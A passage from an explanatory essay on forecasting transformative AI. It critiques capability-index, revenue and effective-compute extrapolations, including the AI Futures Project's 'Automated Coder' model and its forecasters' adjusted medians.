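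Other trends are even less closely connected to the target. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the introduction of reasoning models. No one knows which score would correspond to transformative AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, extrapolates revenue as a rough check. The leading AI companies' revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if it started at about $20 billion and grew 4.1-fold a year. Revenue measures economic effect directly, which suits Cotra's definition of the target, but every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off.

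### Effective compute with a present-day base

The AI Futures Project's main forecast combines a capability trend with a computation requirement. It defines effective compute as the training computation that developers would need to match the frontier models of a given date using the present-day training process. This is Davidson's identity with the present as the base year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* bases the requirement on time horizons instead of comparisons with brains. It extends METR's trend to a horizon that the forecasters guess is long enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a developer's whole coding staff.

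A recent base year shortens the extrapolation, but the estimate still depends on a counterfactual. It is defined as the computation today's process would need to produce an Automated Coder, and no amount may be enough. Effective compute is hard to estimate even when comparing two systems that already exist. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, has said that the model puts GPT-5 about 10,000 times above GPT-4 in effective compute, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate for the same pair was about 500 times.

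The assumed shape of the trend determines in advance whether any amount of compute would be enough. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that some future AI will outperform people at tasks of every length, so the time horizon should eventually reach infinity. By default, the model therefore makes doublings easier as the horizon grows. Suppose, for example, with invented figures, that the next doubling takes 3 times more effective compute and each later one takes 10% fewer orders of magnitude than the one before. Lengthening the horizon a millionfold then takes about 16,000 times more effective compute, and reaching an infinite horizon takes about 59,000 times more. If every doubling took a factor of 3, the millionfold increase would take 3.5 billion times more. Users can also set the model so that doublings stay equally hard or become harder.

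The forecasters deal with the chance that this is wrong partly outside the model. Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030, the model's result with his settings, to mid-2032, mainly because of unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of data. He moved his 90% confidence date from 2062 to 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that current methods learn too little while in use and need too much data, though he thinks both limitations could go away within a few years. Such adjustments can cover any reason for doubt, including an unreachable target, but another forecaster can't tell from Lifland's 23 extra years how likely he thinks an unreachable target is.
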